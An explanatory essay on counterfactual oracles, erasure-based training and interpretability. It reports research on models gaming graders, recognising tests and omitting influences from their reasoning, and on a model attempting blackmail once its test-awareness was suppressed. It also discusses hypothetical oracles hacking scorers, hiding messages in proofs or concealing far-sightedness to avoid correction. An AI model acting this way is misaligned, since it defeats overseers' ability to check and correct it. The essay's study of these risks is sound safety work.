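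Live contests don't need the adjustment. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of evidence from Metaculus, reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. But in September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world and that the questions covered only four months.

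People may still be better calibrated than AI systems. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) puts the calibration error of superforecasters at about 0.03 to 0.05. The trained models described above had errors of 0.104 and 0.128 on questions written by people. These figures come from different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a test about a year earlier found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions.

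### How close this comes to erasure

A settled question resembles an erased one in the most important way, because the model's answer can't change the outcome. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) makes this explicit by replaying past events as fixed histories. A model can revise its forecast as the news arrives, but its forecasts can't affect the news. Scoring a model on settled questions is also much more efficient than erasure, because every question provides a score, no answer has to be erased and nobody has to wait for the outcome.

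With an archive, however, a model may have read about an event during its original training, and the Metaculus review warns that models can't convincingly pretend not to know an outcome. An erased question about next month avoids this problem because the outcome doesn't exist yet.

The archive also contains only what people chose to do. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records will reflect that, and no one can go back and assign the drug at random. Operators who use erasure can set up the test they need.

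The archive also contains other people's forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses market prices as the training target instead of final outcomes and reports better results. Prices can be a better target because an event with a 70% chance either happens or doesn't, so its outcome is a noisy guide to the right forecast, while a busy market's price may be close to 0.7. But a model trained this way learns to predict what traders believe. If traders start to rely on the model, its forecasts will help set the prices used to train later models.

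Forecasts may already be starting to influence outcomes. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Mantic says its forecasts are probably having a small effect on markets, because some customers use them when trading. The company has also worked for the British government. If so, later models will train on outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, as in the ordinary training that Christiano described. Turtel and colleagues say they didn't test such feedback. Hiding a random share of forecasts would leave some outcomes unaffected by the model, but none of these training methods does this.

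### Clear answers that mislead

Armstrong warned entrants that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to its readers, since it describes "another world, that we don't inhabit". This makes the answers hard to check even when they are clear. Suppose the oracle forecasts that a dam will fail in March. Engineers read the forecast and repair the dam, which holds. The oracle may have been right about what would have happened if no one had read the forecast, or the dam may never have been in danger. The engineers can't tell which from the fact that the dam held, so they can only rely on the oracle's record on other, erased forecasts. If someone quoted the forecast without its condition, many readers would conclude that it was wrong.

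Long answers raise a different problem, because readers can understand them completely and still be misled. According to the Hindustan Times article, AI forecasters can explain their reasoning, which helps persuade decision-makers. In the common cold example, the reader got four plausible reasons for the 7%. An equally convincing explanation for 30% might have persuaded the same reader.

Checking a text strictly doesn't make it harmless either. One contest entrant proposed having oracles write mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a simple program could check every step. Another participant replied that it is easy to hide a message in a correct proof by adding unnecessary steps. The program would confirm that the theorem was true but wouldn't detect the message. Asking for the shortest proof would remove most of the room for a hidden message, but then somebody would have to show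 that no shorter proof existed.

Operators could also keep the text hidden and read only a summary of it. One entry described an oracle that had predicted 100 possible messages from the future, ten of them written by a hostile AI. The operators would ask a simple question about the whole set, such as how many messages sounded panicked, and add random noise to the result. With enough noise, changing any one message would change the probability of each possible result by no more than about 1%, so the hostile AI's ten messages could change it by only about 10%, whatever they said. Another participant objected that this would rule out all of their own entries, which depended on people reading the text.

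## How such an oracle is trained, and what training leaves open

The argument so far assumes an oracle that tries to maximise its score. Engineers can't write that goal directly into a neural network. They adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs score well on many examples, and they judge from its behaviour what they have built. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described Armstrong's design in terms of this kind of training, mainly for newcomers who were confused about its purpose. He also listed several safety problems that he thought the design left unsolved.

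### Erasure as a way to choose training examples

Dai's oracle learns from questions with known answers, a method called supervised learning. Suppose Alice asks for Friday's wheat price. After the oracle answers, a random draw determines whether the question is used for training. If it is, the answer stays in isolated storage. On Friday somebody records the real price, which serves as the label, and a program calculates the loss, a measure of the distance between answer and label. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If the question isn't selected, Alice reads the answer and the oracle learns nothing from it. In this setup, Armstrong's "erasure" is the selection of an episode for training.

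Dai added two conditions. The answer must not influence the label, although the people who produce the label may look at the question. The oracle must also keep learning so that it can adjust as the world changes.

The share price example shows why the label has to be independent. Suppose the chance of a fall is 30% if no forecast is published, and 30% plus half of the published probability if one is. The forecast that training settles on then depends on both the training method and whether the forecasts are kept secret.

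| Training method | Forecasts published | Forecasts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 60% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 30% |

Supervised learning treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it, so it stops at the stable forecast of 60%. Reinforcement learning tries different forecasts and makes the ones that score well more likely, so it ends at the manipulative forecast of 100%. When the forecast is hidden, both methods arrive at 30%.

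Hiding the answer is therefore enough to prevent self-confirming forecasts under either method. Dai still preferred supervised learning because it is less likely to encourage cheating. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raised the recorded score, including an answer that triggered a bug in the scoring program. In supervised learning, a fixed formula computes the update from the answer and the label, so such an answer isn't reinforced in the same way. Language models recently trained to forecast mix the two methods, since their training used reinforcement learning on outcomes they couldn't affect.

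### Counterfactual oversight

Paul Christiano had already described much the same arrangement, which he called "counterfactual oversight", in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. He imagined a machine that trades assets and consults a human about a small share of its decisions, say 0.001%. For every decision, it predicts what the human would say if the draw selected that decision, and acts on the prediction. The human can spend hours on a choice that the machine made in seconds, and one person could oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day.

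Christiano argued that the rate of consultation should never be reduced to zero, because people consulted once a century will forget what they are supposed to do, and because a weak predictor needs examples of their judgments. The Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety research, took an interest in the idea. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 from the institute for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight".

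In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compared this with the usual way to build a supervised system, by collecting labelled examples, training on them and then releasing the system. Those examples go out of date and contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Training on a random sample of the questions people are actually asking, chosen after the system has answered them, deals with both problems.

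The guarantee is easy to state. Let x be everything the oracle can observe before it answers, and let T be the event that the draw selects the episode for training. If x gives no information about the draw, then

P(x | T) = P(x | not T)

The oracle gets the same mixture of questions in training and in use, and it can't follow a different policy in each. Its average loss must therefore be the same in both, provided that when someone reads the answer, we measure loss against what would have happened if nobody had read it. This guarantee doesn't cover how reading the answer changes what happens.

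It also concerns averages. Suppose the oracle gives a harmful answer to one rare kind of question. With a 1% chance of selection, people will read an average of 99 such answers before the first one is used for training. That may be tolerable for a bad wheat forecast, but not for an answer that can cause serious harm the first time someone reads it.

Even this protection disappears if the learning stops. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* considers a system that trains for a month and is then deployed without further learning. Without strong assumptions about its training data, nobody can guarantee anything about its later behaviour, and it may repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Strictly limiting the number of mistakes requires telling the system about them and letting it learn from them.

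Christiano thought the full procedure would usually be overkill, and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random draw. He valued the procedure as an extreme case, because if even a nearly perfect solution is practical, people will probably find an adequate one.

### The price of a label

With erasure in 1% of cases, 100,000 questions yield 1,000 labels. At that rate, labelling 5,120 questions, the number Turtel and colleagues used for training, would require asking 512,000. Labelling roughly 52,000, the number Chandak and colleagues collected, would require asking 5.2 million. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, 100,000 questions would yield one label.

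Almost nobody could train an oracle from scratch this way. A more practical plan, raised in the 2019 online discussion of the design, is to train the oracle on old questions first and then use erasures to correct it. Christiano also expected a sophisticated learner to get most of its knowledge from unlabelled data and need few labels.

Corrections would still be slow. Suppose Alice asks 100 questions a day, a new trade policy changes how prices behave, and the oracle needs 50 labels to catch up. At a 1% rate this takes 50 days, during which she reads about 4,950 answers from an oracle that hasn't adjusted. At a 10% rate it takes five days and she reads about 450. Raising the rate after a sudden change is sensible, but she loses more forecasts just when she wants them most. Dai warned that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly while it adjusts, "possibly in a malign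 way".

Michaël Trazzi, who took part in the same online discussion, raised a different problem with learning from rare erasures. Unerased answers earn zero however good they are, so with a 1% chance of erasure, 99 records in 100 show a zero. Trazzi thought these records might be so misleading that the oracle never learned anything.

In expectation the zeros do no harm. An answer that scores 0.8 when erased earns 0.008 on average, and one that scores 0.3 earns 0.003, so the better answer stays ahead. But the difference is hard to detect. A learner that averaged the rewards for each answer would have to try each one about 1,150 times before the gap reached twice its standard error. If the learner ignored unerased episodes, a single erasure of each answer would reveal the difference, and that takes about 100 tries per answer. (This assumes that an answer always gets the same score when it is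 erased.)

The zeros can favour the wrong answer for a while. If the score is minus the squared error, a perfect forecast would earn zero, so an answer that no erasure has yet tested looks better than a good one that has been tested.

Trazzi's impression was that Armstrong considered a zero reward equivalent to no learning, or at worst a cause of delay. A zero reward does cause no learning in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, where the size of each update is proportional to the reward. But many methods first subtract the average reward, so a zero makes the oracle slightly less likely to repeat its answer. These small penalties cancel out over many episodes, but they add noise. Another participant suggested skipping the update after every unerased episode, and Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. Dai's supervised version skips these updates automatically, because the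 oracle receives labels only for answers that nobody read.

### Three oracles with the same record

Dai first claimed that supervised training with independent labels made cheating impossible, as long as the scoring program only measured the distance between two stored values. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which the oracle might be able to influence. Even if the machine were made hard to hack, people would still be "running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

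Turner was the critic who had earlier complained about having to out-engineer a superintelligence. When Dai replied that this seemed true of all AI safety, Turner answered that a good proposal should contain some insight that makes the system less likely to work against its operators. His example was research on AI that cooperates with a person to learn what they want. He didn't expect that method to work in general, but he thought it addressed a cause of the problem.

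By that standard, the counterfactual oracle does fairly well on self-confirming forecasts, since independent labels remove their cause. It does worse on tampering, because preventing it depends on a secure machine. Dai asked whether a simple program and isolated storage would at least make the risk much smaller. Christiano thought this was the wrong question, because gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to hack its scorer. He said the danger was that the oracle might acquire such a goal anyway. Researchers call this the problem of inner alignment, which is whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on or a different one that scored equally well in training.

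Suppose three oracles have answered the same 1,000 erased questions with identical errors. The first, an accurate oracle, tries to minimise the true distance between its answer and the label. The second, a score-seeking oracle, tries to minimise the number that the scoring program records. The third, a far-sighted oracle, tries to score well on all its future questions. Their answers differ only in unusual situations.

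| Situation | Accurate | Score-seeking | Far-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, sound scoring program | Honest forecast | Honest forecast | Honest forecast |
| A bug records zero loss for a certain odd answer | Honest forecast | Odd answer | Odd answer, unless using it would get the bug fixed |
| A slightly wrong forecast would make next month's prices steadier | Honest forecast | Honest forecast | Slightly wrong forecast |

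If all 1,000 questions were ordinary, Alice can't tell from the record which oracle she has. Dai made this point about the accurate and score-seeking oracles, and concluded that people would need another technique to tell them apart, such as examining the models' internals. More generally, Rubi and Johannes point out that many different policies can achieve the lowest loss on the same training data.

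Dai then noticed that even the accurate oracle might be dangerous. Its goal is to minimise the distance between its answer and Friday's wheat price, and it could do that by forecasting 200 and then forcing the price to 200. It would have to break out of its box first, which may be impossible, but it would still have an incentive to look for a way out. He decided that people really want an oracle that minimises the true loss while "pretending that it has no causal influence on the training label". He called this a rather unnatural kind of agent, and added a note to his original post saying he had changed his mind about cheating.

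Recent experiments can distinguish aiming for accuracy from aiming for a high score, at least in language models that do other tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader rewards. In one test, the first copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that acts on what its developers want shouldn't shift its choice toward what it believes the grader rewards.

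A late version of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run, though not equally in all of them. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

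These versions of o3 had received reinforcement learning to improve their abilities but no safety training, so the figures don't describe a released product. The models also weren't trained to forecast. But the figures do show that the score-seeking oracle is a realistic possibility, because ordinary training can produce a model that does what its grader rewards against its developers' wishes, and more training can strengthen this tendency.

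However, the method can't isolate the far-sighted oracle. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or wants it to avoid modification and gain influence later. A model with the second motive is far-sighted, but it would look the same as a model with the first whenever a grader was present. Direct experiments on whether models pursue reward beyond the current episode are hard to find.

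### When the oracle knows that people are reading

All of this assumes that the oracle can't tell which answers people will read. Suppose a hospital exempts emergencies from erasure because its doctors need those forecasts. People then read every emergency forecast, so none is used for training. The oracle may answer emergencies the way it learned to answer routine questions, and probably will if the two are similar. But an oracle that was honest about routine questions and manipulative about emergencies would do just as well in training.

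The same gap exists whenever a model trains only on settled questions and people then use it for open ones. A question about an election in 2024 looks different from one about next month, and training has never corrected the model on a forecast that anybody could act on.

Current models are quite good at a related task, telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

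Such figures depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Every model that Li and colleagues compared rated conversations written by one version of Claude as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. Other researchers they cite altered the internal signals associated with this recognition, and safety-related behaviour changed as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguish internally between tests and real use.

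A draw made after the oracle answers should defeat this ability, because erased and read questions come from the same source and look the same. Alice can check for leaks by asking a capable model to guess, from the questions alone, which ones the draw later selected. The model's AUROC should be about 0.5, and a clearly higher score would suggest a pattern that the oracle could also learn, such as an exemption for emergencies.

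An oracle that can't predict when it will be scored can't save its good behavior for those times, but it can still gamble. If a far-sighted oracle has an answer that would secure its aims if it were read even once, that answer has a 99% chance of being read and a 1% chance of getting a bad score, followed by a small correction. The safety of this design therefore depends on whether training produces far-sighted oracles.

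### The argument about myopia

In 2019, Dai and several commenters argued about myopia, which here means caring only about the score in the current episode. A participant called Ofer began by imagining a training method that replaces a model's parameters with random ones after each episode it fails, and leaves them alone after each success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will last about ten episodes. One that uses each episode to make sure it succeeds in the next could last forever. After a long enough run, the surviving model would probably be far-sighted, even though the method uses only the result of the current episode.

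Dai replied that gradient descent calculates how each parameter affected the loss in the present episode, so it should move away from parameters that sacrifice accuracy now for an advantage later. Ofer agreed that he had misunderstood this, but thought his argument might still apply to evolutionary methods, which keep successful models and discard the rest. In November 2019, after someone else pointed out a mistake, he added a note saying that the argument didn't seem to apply to commonly used learning algorithms.

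Evan Hubinger distinguished two ways a model could become far-sighted. Some training methods run many models side by side and keep those that do best over a long period, which rewards far-sightedness directly. In that case the fault lies in the objective. But Hubinger also found it quite plausible that scoring each episode separately could produce a far-sighted model, if such models are simpler or easier for training to find.

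Dai thought gradient descent probably couldn't get stuck at such a model, because a model that plans ahead presumably has parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and gradient descent would keep reducing them until the model was fully myopic. Hubinger disagreed. In reinforcement learning, an episode can have many steps, and a number called the discount factor determines how much later steps count, but nothing in training specifies how much the next episode should count. Hubinger argued that if an agent's actions in one episode can affect the next, it would most naturally learn to apply the same discount across episodes. Dai answered that an oracle trained by supervised learning needs no steps within an episode, so it wouldn't learn a discount that it could extend to later episodes.

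A small calculation shows what each of them got right. Let h be the weight that an oracle gives to later questions, and let k be how much its present answer could improve its later scores. Suppose its answer differs from its honest forecast by h × k. Its squared error then rises by h²k², and gradient descent reduces h at a rate proportional to 2hk². With h at 0.5 and k at 2, the answer is off by 1 and gradient descent reduces h quickly. If k is zero throughout training, h stays where it started. Gradient descent removes far-sightedness that makes answers less accurate in training, as Dai said. It has no effect on far-sightedness that never changes the answers in training, either because they couldn't improve later scores or because the oracle deliberately conceals its far-sightedness to avoid correction.

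Christiano suggested asking, for any unwanted property, whether the training method makes models with that property more likely to survive. Ofer's imaginary method clearly does. Christiano saw no obvious way for ordinary methods to do so, and he said that most of them are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best reward per episode. He knew of no mechanical test for checking a new algorithm. His claim was about what the training process optimises, so it doesn't rule out Hubinger's worry about the resulting model's goals.

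Some later work aims to train myopia into systems that take many steps. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward, so that rewards from later steps do not reinforce earlier actions. The immediate reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be in future, which gives the agent some foresight without letting it learn from tricks that succeeded later. An oracle that answers one question per episode already has the simplest form of this restriction. Neither method determines what a model would do with an opportunity that never arose in training.

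Myopia might not be enough. Ofer imagined an oracle that cares only about its present loss but isn't sure which copy of itself it is. It might arrange for many copies to run in conditions where a perfect score was certain, because it would then probably be one of those copies. Christiano replied that training would penalise this behaviour if it ever appeared during training, so it was another inner alignment problem. Dai similarly thought that, because inner alignment could fail in so many ways, it was better to look for a general solution than to block each failure separately.

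### What the oracle learns from its labels

Even if training produced exactly the oracle Dai wanted, it would predict labels, and someone else might control them. Dai's examples were an unfriendly government and a hostile AI. Suppose a government takes over the office that publishes wheat prices and plans to report 150 whatever the market does. The oracle's best forecast is then 150, because that will be the label. Alice wanted the real price, but she gets the government's false figure a month before it is published. A government that knew about the oracle could also set the labels to reward answers that harm the oracle's users, as in the earlier example of a hostile AI that manipulates the wheat market. Alice could make this harder by collecting prices from several independent sources.

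Dai also described a stranger version, in which the oracle comes to believe that it is probably in a simulation whose creators will change the labels at a particular moment. It would then give the answer those creators wanted, even if the belief was wrong and Alice was real. He thought it was wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to claim that they had presented designs that are both safe and useful while such problems remained.

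Dai's last concern was that no oracle could predict a person's writing exactly, so it would have to use a simplified model of the person, which might leave out something important. He worried that the oracle might end up predicting a human-like agent with values that no human has. On everyday subjects its answers could be almost indistinguishable from a real person's, and the average loss would be low.

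The loss might not reflect the difference even when it appeared. Suppose the oracle has to predict an engineer's instruction, "Do not restart the pump before the valve is closed." If it leaves out "not", it still gets nine of the ten words right. A simple measure of distance between texts would score that answer better than a clumsy paraphrase with the correct meaning.

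## Whether the reasoning behind an answer can be inspected

The counterfactual oracle's reward, R = I_E × S(F, o), depends on the erasure, the answer and the outcome, but not on the reasons for the answer. Suppose two oracles both forecast that a company's shares will close at £80. One compared this quarter's orders with last year's, and the other used a pattern in shipping records that no economist has described. They get the same score, and nothing in the design makes either method readable or favours methods that people would recognise.

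### Whether inspection is needed

Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument supports the view that good incentives make inspection unnecessary. If manipulation earns no reward and the oracle picks whichever answer earns the most, Alice doesn't need to read its reasoning, however strange it is.

The opposing view is that people can't tell from a record of good answers which objective the oracle learned, since the accurate, score-seeking and far-sighted oracles all have the same record. Somebody therefore has to look inside the oracle, as Wei Dai suggested.

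The two arguments are compatible, but the claim that only inspection could settle the matter is slightly too strong. Alice could also stage an unusual situation, for example by planting a bug that records a perfect score for the answer 999, and see whether the oracle uses it. But an oracle might recognise the trap and not use the bug.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives an example of this difficulty. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model, a staged opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It made no attempt in 180 runs, and in 71% of them its written reasoning identified the scenario as a test. The researchers then suppressed internal signals linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional". With these suppressed, the model identified the test in only 3% of runs and attempted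 blackmail in 13 of 180. It still declined in the large majority, reasoning that blackmail was wrong. But the staged test had made the model look safer than it was, which the researchers discovered by altering its internal signals.

The case for inspection assumes that an objective leaves traces that people can find and understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a prediction without an explanation to a prophecy. Listeners can believe it only on outside evidence, such as the predictor's record or what they know about its training. That evidence may be enough to trust an ordinary price forecast, but not to judge the oracle's objective.

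### Asking the oracle to explain itself

The obvious remedy is to ask for reasons along with the number. Call the explanation e. If the reward remains I_E × S(F, o), then e makes no difference to it. A true account, a flattering one and a blank page all earn the same, so an oracle that pursues this reward has no reason to mislead Alice through e, and no reason to inform her either. What it writes will depend on habits left over from earlier training, such as imitating the way people justify forecasts. (This argument and the next few are inferences from the form of the reward, not experimental results.)

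There is also no outcome to score the explanation e against. Anyone can check a forecast of £80 against Friday's closing price, but e is about a computation inside the machine. If e mentions falling orders, Alice can check whether orders fell, but that wouldn't show whether the oracle used the orders to reach £80.

Suppose Alice adds a human rating, A(e), so that the reward becomes

R = I_E × [S(F, o) + A(e)]

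Rating the explanation requires someone to read text from an episode that was supposed to have no readers. Alice can protect the forecast by making the rater wait until after Friday, when the price can no longer react. But her rating now counts towards the oracle's reward, so the oracle does better by impressing her. If the true explanation is a weighted sum of 4,000 faint signals, the rater may give it three out of ten and give eight to a neat but false story about a lost contract, so the oracle would get a higher reward for the story. A more expert rater would catch more of the false stories, but she couldn't see the computation either. A program that imitates people's ratings would also score neat stories higher, and it might have flaws of its own that the oracle could exploit.

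Alice could instead ask an analyst to write her own explanation, h, without seeing the oracle's, and score the distance between the two texts:

R = I_E × [S(F, o) − d(e, h)]

This fits the design well, because h is a measurable outcome that the hidden text can't affect. The oracle's best explanation is a prediction of what the analyst will write. If the oracle forecasts that the shares will close at £80 but the analyst expects £95, the oracle will attach an argument for £95 to its forecast of £80. Alice could tell the analyst about the £80 after Friday and ask her to explain that instead, but the analyst would be inventing reasons for a number she didn't produce. Either way, Alice gets a human explanation, not the oracle's own.

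In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might know about the theft, so people train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where they are confident of the answer. Training could produce a model that reports what it knows, or one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers whenever the camera can be trusted, so the training examples don't distinguish them. An oracle that learns to match an analyst's explanation is deliberately trained to predict a person's beliefs.

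One can do somewhat better by testing whether an explanation predicts the oracle's other answers. Alice could give the explanation to a second program, ask it what the oracle would forecast if orders rose by 5%, and compare its guess with the oracle's actual reply. But an explanation can predict every answer and still describe the wrong process. Someone who multiplies 19 by 21 might do long multiplication or might notice that the product is 20² − 1. Both methods give 399, so an account of either one predicts the other's result.

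Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activity at each stage. Alice needs an explanatorily faithful explanation, because a wrong one, "This oracle minimises its true error", correctly predicts how the score-seeking oracle will answer every ordinary question.

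### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation added afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, because the model uses it as input while generating the rest of its response. Rewarding accurate answers therefore also trains the model to write reasoning that leads to them, but that reasoning may omit relevant information.

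Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate levelled off far short of full disclosure. An oracle that learns from outcomes gets much the same kind of training.

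Newer models leave other things out of what they write. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. A tool for reading Claude's internal activity found signs that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations. The tool makes mistakes, so these are estimates, but the large gap between tests and real use suggests that it detects something real.

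In another experiment, which bears more directly on explanations, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of goals with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. Internal readings at that moment contained a strong "BUT", yet the text contained no objection. When the researchers instead started the reply with a factual error, or with a choice that plainly contradicted a fictional person's aims, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. So the model can argue fluently for a conclusion it didn't reach by those arguments, and someone who read only the arguments couldn't tell.

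Written reasoning can still expose a bad plan if the model writes the plan down. But an oracle could list five true facts about the company and leave out the consideration Alice most wanted to know about, such as how traders would react to the oracle's forecast.

### Reading words from internal activity

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of stages called layers. Researchers can record every activation exactly, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

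The tool that Gurnee and colleagues built for this, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the earlier activation shifts the later one. The researchers average it over positions in 1,000 sample texts. To read a particular activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last step, which converts an activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones this activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging separates a general tendency to mention a concept from the way the model uses it in one sentence.

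The words in the readout often name intermediate steps that the model never writes. When researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The pattern therefore helped produce the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies language model internals, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

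The result most relevant to the three oracles comes from a model that other researchers had trained with a hidden objective. It was taught that the systems that score AI answers have biases, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and to exploit those biases without telling anyone. Gurnee and colleagues gave it ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", and read its activations just before it replied. "Reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the top 25 words in these readings. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without this objective.

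This is encouraging, because similar evidence might expose a score-seeking oracle while it answers questions about wheat. But the researchers knew what the training had planted, so they knew which words to look for. Alice would have to interpret a word like "score" without that knowledge. An accurate oracle may also represent the fact that a program will score it, because that is part of how its world works. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lists show which concepts are present but not how the model connects them, so an oracle that only represents the scoring and one that aims for a high score could produce similar lists.

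An objective could also be invisible in the readouts on ordinary questions. A second model in the study had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become more broadly misaligned. Its readouts on 40 everyday coding requests contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", even when nothing in the request suggested deception, but its readouts on other kinds of request contained no such signal. Alice could likewise examine thousands of wheat forecasts and learn nothing about an aim that becomes active only in a war or a financial crisis.

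Much of a model's processing doesn't show up in these lists. Anthropic estimates that the patterns account for less than a tenth of internal activity and hold a few dozen concepts at a time. When researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and retrieved facts from a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This gives some reason to hope that the plans of a far-sighted oracle would be visible, since planning several forecasts ahead takes many steps. But the same evidence suggests that a harmful way of answering could escape notice if training had rewarded it often enough, because it might become automatic, like grammar, and no longer need those patterns. This is one reason Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the patterns would be sufficient.

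The method also depends on the model's output being words. The researchers suspect that the patterns are verbal because a language model can only produce words. For an oracle that outputs only prices, the same calculation would produce a ranked list of prices. Armstrong and O'Rourke's numerical oracle is safer to read because a number leaves little room for persuasion, but its numerical output also makes it harder to inspect with this kind of tool.

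### Translating activations into sentences

A list of words leaves a lot to interpretation, so other researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. One type, confusingly called an activation oracle, learns to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that its training examples have to come from cases where researchers already know what an activation contains. For example, researchers can give the model a secret instruction and ask the activation oracle what it was. Nobody has a reliable set of examples labelled "wants a high score" and "wants to be accurate", so as with the diamond and the camera, researchers looking for a counterfactual oracle's objective would have to trust the tool outside the cases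 it learned from.

Their own method avoids the need for labels. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. A description is good if somebody who had only the description could rebuild the activation. In effect, this gives an explanation the measurable target that Alice's oracle lacked, by moving the target inside the machine.

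The researchers measure success by how much of the variation in activations the reconstructions capture. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Both copies first practise on summaries of text, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The target doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle settle on a private code. Training on summaries and penalising drift from ordinary language keep the descriptions readable, but don't prevent false details. In one example, the verbaliser's description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions tend to be right about themes even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs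 at neighbouring points in the text.

An invented motive is much harder to catch than an invented phrase, which anyone can catch by reading the original text. If the verbaliser wrote that Alice's oracle was planning for next month's questions, she couldn't look up whether this was true. She would have to treat the claim as a hypothesis and test it some other way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this procedure when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently treated the user as a native Russian speaker. In one conversation the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched the training data and found English translations of questions paired with untranslated replies, which confirmed the cause that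 the descriptions had pointed to.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a starving rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. About half the time, this stopped the model from ending the line with "rabbit". The method can therefore influence a plan, but it doesn't capture all of it.

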